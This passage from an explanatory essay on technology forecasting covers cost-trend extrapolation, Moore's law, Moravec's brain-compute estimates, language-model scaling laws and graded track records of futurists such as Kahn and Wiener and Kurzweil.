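Solar forecasts also have wide ranges, which headline figures often leave out. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal-fired electricity cost about 5 cents at the time, so the forecast allowed for solar to be much cheaper than coal or twice as expensive.

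Researchers have also begun to combine trends with expert judgement. A new technology may have no cost record to extend, and experts have been poor at guessing future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts instead judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how much each doubling of production will reduce the cost. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the estimated cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

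### From unit costs to other forecasts

Farmer and Lafond claim that a forecaster with good data on a technology's past costs can give a range for its future unit cost and know roughly how often such ranges are right. They do not claim to forecast events such as a war, a court ruling or a manufacturer's bankruptcy, which have no comparable yearly series to extend.

Forecasts of unit costs can inform large decisions. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts*, Way and colleagues (2022) applied tested cost forecasts to three scenarios for the world's energy system. They found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change. The cost trends do not show whether governments and companies will choose the rapid move. *From Sputnik to Starship* likewise forecasts that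 the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year.

Forecasting how much of a technology people will buy is harder than forecasting its cost. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Quartz reported that adoption of renewable energy had lagged even where costs had fallen faster than experts forecast, because of climate politics and opposition from established energy companies. The Northwest utilities, too, had extended a trend in demand rather than unit cost.

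## The case for computation as the anchor

Many people who forecast AI go a step further than Farmer and Lafond. They use the growth of computation to date events that have no long record of their own, such as the year when a machine will match a person at some task. Their argument has three premises:

1. Computation grows at a steady rate that people can measure.
2. What machines can do depends heavily on how much computation they use.
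3. Forecasters can estimate how much computation a given capability needs.

A forecaster can then calculate when the capability will arrive. If it needs *R* operations per second, an affordable machine now performs *C*, and computation doubles every *d* years, the wait is *d* × log₂(*R*/*C*) years. A task that needs 1,000 times today's computation is about ten doublings away, or 20 years if each doubling takes two. The method's main attraction is its tolerance of error. At that rate, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of ten will put the date only 6.6 years too early, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

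### Why the growth might be steady

Moore's law began with very little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) explains that larger chips hold more components, but beyond some size so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises sharply. The cost-minimizing number had doubled every year, and Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a ten-year forecast from five years of data is risky, because error in estimating the growth rate accounts for two-thirds of the forecast's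 error variance.

The forecast came true all the same. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore put the growth at about 65,000-fold, or 16 doublings in the 16 years since 1959. He attributed part of it to line widths shrinking from 25 micrometres to 5, which would fit about 25 times as many components into the same area. The rest came from larger chips and from circuit designs that wasted less space. Moore thought designers had little space left to save, so he cut his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

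Growth from several sources, like other aggregates, can be steadier than growth from any one source. Suppose ten independent sources contribute equally to a doubling every two years. If one stops contributing, the doubling time rises only to 2.2 years.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes how experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that chips could not shrink much further. The finest details were approaching 3 micrometres, almost as small as the wavelength of the light that printed them, and the engineers expected the chips to overheat soon. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Many of these solutions had existed in laboratories for years before companies had a reason to pay for them.

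Customers supplied that reason. People find new uses for computing as it gets cheaper, the new sales pay for the next improvement, and a company that falls behind loses business. But this also means the sources of growth are not fully independent, because they all need money from the same industry.

### A projection that became a plan

A chip factory buys lithography machines, chemicals, wafers and design software from different suppliers, and each supplier wants its product to be ready when the others are. Suppliers lose sales if a tool arrives late or two years early. Moore's law gave everyone a date to work towards. In the 1990s the American semiconductor industry wrote a national roadmap that set out what each part of the process would have to achieve by which year. An international version followed, and the industry kept updating it until 2016.

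The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a technical trend can persist partly because people expect it to and invest accordingly. Mollick (2006) applies this idea to the history of Moore's law, which he treats as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He finds that foreign competition helped establish the law as a fact in the industry. Moore came to a similar view. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he grew comfortable with the name "Moore's law" only when the law had almost begun to drive the industry.

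Moore's Law was only partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, though. Setting a target could not make an impossible chip possible, and manufacturers would have competed on price and speed without one. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits engineers' ingenuity and market incentives as well as the expectation itself. Nobody can rerun the industry's history without the law to see how much the expectation added.

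Keeping to the plan became steadily more expensive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, counting researchers as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the 1971 size would now need about 36 years for each doubling. The curve stayed straight because companies kept increasing what they spent on it, although it looks like a steady natural process on a graph.

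### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did more than anyone else to turn the growth of computation into forecasts of when AI would arrive. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he found that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec set out to calculate how much faster computers needed to be.

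His best-known estimate starts from the retina, whose function scientists understand unusually well. The calculation in his 1998 paper runs as follows:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
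- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that a program can reproduce its work without copying each neuron. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3×10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check adds little support for the estimate, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

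His estimates changed over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 |
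| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine in the 2020s |

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay Hans Moravec wrote in the 1970s, suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". That date, his earliest, failed because nobody funded a programme on the scale of Apollo. Between 1988 and 1998 his estimate of the computing power required rose tenfold, but his forecast date for a $1,000 machine with that power hardly moved, because computing was also getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

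The hardware forecasts from 1988 did very well. By 2004, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a $6 million machine that ran at over 10 trillion operations per second. In 2023, AMD sold a graphics card rated at 21.4 trillion operations per second for $269.99, according to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*. That is twice the 1988 target, seven years early and for much less than $1,000. At the same price per operation, $1,000 would buy about 79 trillion operations per second, close to the 1998 target. This comparison overstates the card's value because the rated speed applies only to arithmetic that suits the card, and the price excludes the rest of the computer, but few forecasts made 35 years ahead have come so close.

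Moravec's forecasts of what machines would do were much less accurate. In 1999 he expected human-sized robots that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. The computing power he forecast arrived on time, but without the robots. Using his estimate of the brain's computing power, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, calculated that equivalent hardware would have become cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour in about 2009, and would have cost about a thirtieth as much by 2015. She concluded that if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

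One explanation is that training a program takes far more computation than running it. Moravec partly foresaw this, and suggested that factories might train robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. For a robot with a human-level brain, that means 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ operations in four months. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. To account for training, a forecasting model published after Moravec's, known as biological anchors, kept the comparison with the brain but estimated the computation needed for training instead of running. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made extrapolations similar to Moravec's famous.

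### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argues more generally that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. A researcher who treats her computer's speed as fixed can improve her program only by putting more of her own knowledge into it. But if price-performance keeps growing by 49 percent a year, a team can buy about seven times as much computation for the same money by the end of a five-year project. A method that can use the extra computation will then overtake one that cannot.

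Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, most researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, and Sutton recalls their dismay when Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves. According to Moravec's figures, the best programs rose from a beginner's rating of about 800 to over 2,700 between 1956 and 1997, while the number of moves they could examine grew ten-million-fold. If computation accounted for the whole gain, each doubling added about 80 rating points, but Moravec attributes some of the gain to better ideas and to libraries of opening moves.

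In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton chose four cases in which methods that relied on computation had already succeeded, so they cannot show how often the lesson fails. People also had to invent those methods, and in vision and speech this took decades. His argument is strong advice about which research to pursue, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when a given problem will be solved.

### Scaling laws

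Researchers at OpenAI soon described the relationship between computation and performance mathematically. They studied language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If *p* is always 5 percent, the loss is about 3.0.

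Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. They found that the loss fell as a power of training compute, *C*:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Here *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how the researchers divide it into tokens. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, which raises the corresponding probability from 5 percent to 6.9 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. The gains are small, but they were regular across eight orders of magnitude of computation, and the shape of the network made little difference.

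One proposed explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. A model learns the common patterns first. With more computation, it learns rarer ones, which reduce the average loss by less because they come up less often.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.5 times as large, but the training text only 1.8 times as long. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

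The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. Part of the earlier error came from measuring models partway through long training runs. Training normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, so a model measured before that stage scores worse than one that has completed a shorter run with the same amount of training. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

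Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

They also added a floor to the formula, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Even this fit contained a mistake, since their software had stopped before finding the best values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and obtained:

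*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 0.16 is above the floor. Ten times the computation, split equally between parameters and tokens, would reduce the part above the floor by about a third but the total loss by less than 3 percent. A forecaster who extended the original 11 percent rule would expect far too much improvement, although the two teams used different texts, so their losses are not strictly comparable.

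Later work also makes the contributions of computation and ideas harder to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and Hoffmann and colleagues' new balance of model size and training data. Both save more computation in larger models. Algorithmic progress that looks steady may therefore come mostly from the growth of computation, which made these two inventions more valuable every year. That would support Sutton, but the estimate extrapolates from the experiments to much larger models.

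### From loss to useful work

People buy language models to perform tasks, and a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in performance. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, Gopher's loss was only about 1.3 percent higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the set of exam questions that the 2022 forecasting tournament also used. Loss alone also does not show which tasks will improve.

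Performance on tasks can also improve unevenly. If a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of attempts. At 99 percent a step, it succeeds in 82 percent. Steady improvement on each step then looks like a sudden new ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks closely followed a simple linear trend only 39 percent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

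*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when researchers hold the training text fixed, loss corresponds closely to capability, even across different network designs. But developers change their training text from one model to the next, so this result is more useful for planning a single company's next model than for forecasting the industry.

Computation predicts broad test scores fairly well among the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025, using a harder version of MMLU. Ten times the training compute raised the odds of a correct answer about 2.2-fold, enough to lift a score of 50 percent to 69. At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, though that figure relies heavily on comparing two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5.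 Across all 809 models, computation explained only 32 percent of the variation, and a single company's models could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used it.

### The requirement and the budget

Moravec's estimates of the brain's speed span a factor of 100, and nobody knows which is closest or whether the brain is the right comparison. How much this uncertainty affects a forecast depends on the growth rate the forecaster uses. If computation grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 49 percent a year, a millionfold error in the estimated requirement would move the forecast date by about 35 years. If it grows fivefold a year, as training compute has since 2020, the same error would move the date by less than nine years. The faster curve therefore gives more precise dates, but investors could stop it more easily because most of the growth in training compute comes from rising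 budgets.

Growth in the computing power used by AI programs has already stopped once for a long period. By Moravec's account, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so the groups used advances in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A forecaster in 1960 who knew the future price of computing exactly would still have overestimated the computing power AI researchers would be using in 1990 by about 17 doublings.

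*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in computation would affect the task horizon. It uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computation, in which growth slows after about 2028, and assumes that the horizon's growth slows in proportion. For example, if the horizon doubles every four months while training compute grows fivefold a year, it would double about every nine months once training compute only doubled each year. The delay would be smaller if researchers kept finding better methods at the old rate despite the slowdown, and larger if most of their past progress depended on growth in computation.

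## Why expert and lay predictions have missed

Moravec forecast computing power well, but the household robots he expected did not arrive. Similarly, researchers who have graded larger collections of old predictions find that forecasts about computing have usually done better than forecasts about other technologies, and that forecasts of a technology have done better than forecasts of its effects. The overall accuracy they report depends heavily on the grading rules.

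### The scored collections

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that the status quo would continue were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. For example, a forecaster might foresee that most families would own a car but not how cars would change town centres.

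Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book of scenarios, *The Year 2000*, also listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the authors had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

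About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave the highest scores to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and the lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50 percent in any of the other eight fields.

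Albright attributes this to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967. The economist John Kay adds that Kahn and Wiener had extended the historical pace of innovation to every field, and that it then slowed in most of them. In 1939 travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by liner, and thirty years later they could do it in six hours by jet. Kahn and Wiener expected giant supersonic aircraft and personal flying platforms to follow, but in 1999 the crossing still took about six hours. Even in electronics they made a large error, expecting people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer because they did not foresee how small and cheap processors would become.

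Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each of their 100 innovations was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these opinions. They described another 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour correspond to a probability of 83 percent, so the first 100 should have been likelier than that. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which "very likely" meant a probability as low as 65 percent, but this does not fit the description of the second list. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of the first 100 a probability of 90 percent, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. In their defence, they also wrote that the book does not try to predict any particular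 aspect of the future.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the forecast range, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, and forecasts for 11 years or more only 14 percent. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast range on either side of the predicted date. Long-range forecasts therefore did worse despite having more room for error, since the margin was three years either way for a ten-year forecast and six for a 20-year forecast. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

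These figures come from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), but their own results were much better. They both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and extracted 81 predictions for around 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions, mostly as 0 or 1, with fractions for partial success. The average grade was 0.76.

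Much of the gap between 76 and 14 percent probably comes from different definitions of success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any country had a tested prototype by 2020, however early it had appeared. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a system expected in 25 years that arrived in ten would have counted as a failure. Some of the military predictions were also safe. One said that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989. Two sources made opposite predictions about whether an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, so one of them had to be right. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, but they consider it a more serious limitation that they did not count important technologies that nobody predicted.

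Their results split in the same way as Albright's. Predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. By their significance test, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The test is weaker because they defined the two groups after seeing the scores, but Albright had already reported a similar split in a different set of forecasts.

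None of these averages has a proper baseline. Kott and Perconti cite a rare case where readers can work one out. In 1981, forecasters predicted whether each of 18 statements about mental health care would come true within 30 years, and they were right about 13, or 72 percent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so the result is only modest evidence of skill.

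### Karnofsky against Luu

Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether forecasts made decades ahead, such as those about advanced AI, deserve any trust. When he wrote about the question in 2022, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. As Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains, he wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A small firm, Arb Research, searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead:

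| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear ones | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher percentages and calls the overall record "fine". Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky concedes that no clear benchmark exists for a good score, so he judges by how hard the predictions look.

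The programmer Dan Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one had a poor record. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10 percent of the time. Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Luu's rules differ from Karnofsky's in several ways:

- Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the percentage. Luu counts them as misses and leaves out only the predictions that are truly ambiguous. Under his rule, Asimov would score somewhere between 35 and 44 percent.
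- Luu requires every part of a prediction to be true. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process like natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but Luu marked the prediction false because genetic algorithms were not.
- Luu refuses to grade statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could contradict them. Arb sometimes counted such statements as correct.

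A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how the grader treats predictions with several parts. Suppose each prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. A grader who scores the parts separately will report about 70 percent, while one who requires all three to be right will report about 34 percent. Requiring all three is fair to a reader who would have acted on the whole prediction, but it penalises forecasters for giving detail, which makes a prediction more useful.

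The near-miss rule changes the three novelists' scores by less than ten percentage points, too little to explain why Luu's futurists did so much worse. Luu accepts that the novelists would still beat the futurists under stricter grading. The rest of the difference comes from which forecasters each man chose to grade and how literally he read their predictions.

Karnofsky's evidence shows that some people have made difficult predictions 30 or more years ahead that came true, but it is much less useful for deciding which forecaster to believe. On the predictions Arb rated hardest, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong, and the study offers no way for a reader in 1964 to have known which of them to trust. Luu recommends trusting people who know a subject deeply and examine their own past errors, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, whom he scores at about 50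 percent. But Luu admits that he picked his successful forecasters from memory, and most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead. Wise, using a broader sample, found almost no benefit from expertise.

### Kurzweil as a test case

Kurzweil is useful for comparing grading rules because he attached dates to his predictions and several people have graded them. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong split the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. He allowed two extra years for the predictions to come true and told the volunteers not to penalise trivial ones, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true. A second group of volunteers graded the same chapter separately. In 2020 Armstrong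 repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

| Grading | Year of the forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own count (127 of 147) | 2009 | 86% |
| First volunteers, true or weakly true | 2009 | 42% |
| Second volunteers, true or weakly true | 2009 | 30% |
| 2020 volunteers, true or weakly true | 2019 | 24% |
| 2020 volunteers, average rating closest to "true" | 2019 | 3% |
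| Luu, strict reading of Wikipedia's list | 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

The two rows for 2020 use the same ratings. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12 percent of the ratings were "true", 12 percent "weakly true" and 52 percent "false". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true". That method is harsh because a few dissenting volunteers can pull an average away from "true". If each prediction is given its most common rating, 14 count as true. With every method, outside graders scored Kurzweil far below his own figure, and the volunteers found him less accurate at 20 years than at ten.

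Kurzweil's hardware forecasts also became less accurate the further ahead he looked. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations a second by 2009. Luu calls this technically true but objects that the number means little unless Kurzweil specifies the kind of calculation. For 2019, Kurzweil expected 20 quadrillion (2×10¹⁶) calculations a second for $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion a second, and puts the forecast about 1,000 times too high. Graphics cards offered more computation per dollar than an iMac, but even at the price per operation of the AMD card from 2023, $6,000 would buy only about 480 trillion operations a second, about a fortieth of what Kurzweil predicted for 2019.

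Kurzweil's two forecasts together imply that a dollar would buy 5,000 times as much computation in 2019 as in 2009, a doubling about every ten months. He believed the growth rate would keep rising. Luu traces this belief to a curve that combined chips with one much older machine, and says engineers at the time already expected progress to slow. Smaller transistors had let chips run faster without overheating, but that benefit was about to end. Moravec extended a steadier trend, and his forecast was much more accurate over a longer period.

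The forecasts for 2009 allow a cleaner test of whether progress in hardware predicts changes in daily life, because the hardware did arrive. Kurzweil wrongly expected that by then people would create most text by speaking to their computers and that driverless cars would be in use on highways. For 2019, he expected household robots everywhere and a ban on driving on highways without computer assistance. His predictions about virtual reality did worst. The 2020 volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all about virtual reality and its uses, and rated all five false.

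The predictions they rated most accurate were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. Neither depended on the exact speed of computers. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* fairly notes, in Kurzweil's favour, that his software forecasts did better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation became good enough for everyday use shortly before 2020, which few people would have predicted from the methods of 1999.

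### Where the errors come from

People who extend a curve by intuition usually underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated this in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one task, participants saw a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the last year's increase of 93 gets 613. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an estimate below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

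This bias could help explain why the superforecasters of 2022 expected so little growth in spending on AI. It cannot explain the errors of Kahn and Wiener on flying platforms or Kurzweil on computers, because they expected too much. Participants in the experiment were told, in effect, that the growth would continue, but a real forecaster has to decide whether it will. A forecaster who uses a formula can avoid the error Wagenaar and Sagaria found and still extend a curve that is about to flatten or was never exponential. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. Luu gives the actual annual increase at the time as 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration.

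Overconfidence makes both kinds of error more harmful. Muehlhauser cites a 1982 review by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues of experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were of each answer. It found that untrained people who said they were 90 percent sure of answers to moderately hard or hard questions were typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did far worse and were right about 45 percent of the time. Luu thinks a sensible forecast made in 2000 about computers in 2022 would have given a range of outcomes, with a high probability of much slower progress and some probability that a new technique would maintain the old pace.

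A forecast can also go wrong because its main assumption is out of date. In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared decades of American forecasts about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that the core assumptions affected accuracy more than the sophistication of the method, and he called the habit of relying on old assumptions "assumption drag". Population forecasters, for example, continued to assume low birth rates after the baby boom had begun, an error that a more elaborate model would not have corrected.

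*Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), by Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, suggests why people are slow to give up an assumption. Participants read case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the cases. Many participants still believed the theory, especially if they had written an explanation of why it might be true. Professional forecasters regularly write such explanations. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, Luu recounts, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" and kept the theory.

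Assumption drag does not always have a psychological cause, however. Some superforecasters misjudged the price of computation because they had old data. Trend extrapolation also depends on a core assumption, the growth rate, which may be just as outdated as the birth rate in a population forecast.

Forecasters also have an incentive to make bold predictions, because one that comes true attracts attention and most people soon forget one that fails. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise. In two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that people who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall (*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, 2010). Someone who often predicts extremes will occasionally be right about one, while a careful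 forecaster rarely predicts any. An audience that chooses experts by their most spectacular success will therefore tend to choose badly. Some professions reward caution instead, as with the energy experts who feared ridicule if they forecast large falls in the cost of solar power.

Finally, forecasters confuse what people could do with what they would want to do. Kay notes that automated grocery and department stores, also on the 1967 list, were technically feasible by the time he wrote, but customers did not want them. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that households would have many of them by 2005. Mack, in *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, argues that consumers' response matters as much as the invention.

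The pandemic of 2020 came close to a natural experiment on how societies adopt technology. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The software existed by then, but most were still held in person. A few months later, in many countries, most moved online. The technology had barely changed, but people could no longer meet safely, and schools returned to their classrooms once they could. Even a forecaster who had known the quality and price of video calls in every year could not have predicted when the change would happen. Wise's finding that people predict the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself makes sense if effects depend on choices like these.

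### Are quantitative methods really better?

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. But forecasters can only fit a curve to something that people have measured for years. In 1967, for example, there was no data on human hibernation to extrapolate. Quantities with long records may be easier to forecast by any method, so the finding doesn't show that forecasters should replace judgement with curves wherever they can.

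Comparing the success rates of trend curves and experts can mislead when the two are used for different kinds of questions. Suppose that any method succeeds 60 percent of the time on steady, well-measured quantities and 20 percent of the time on new inventions. Forecasters use curves for 45 steady quantities and five inventions, and they ask experts about five steady quantities and 45 inventions. The curves will succeed 56 percent of the time and the experts 24 percent, even though both methods are equally good on each kind of question.

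In the scored collections, accuracy varied by subject. Kahn and Wiener compiled a single list covering all nine of Albright's fields, and their accuracy ranged from 80 percent in computing to 50 percent or less elsewhere. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not determine why from their data.

They also found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This difference may again reflect the questions each was used to answer. A trend curve includes dates, so it suits questions about timing, whereas an expert can name a possible invention before there is anything to measure.

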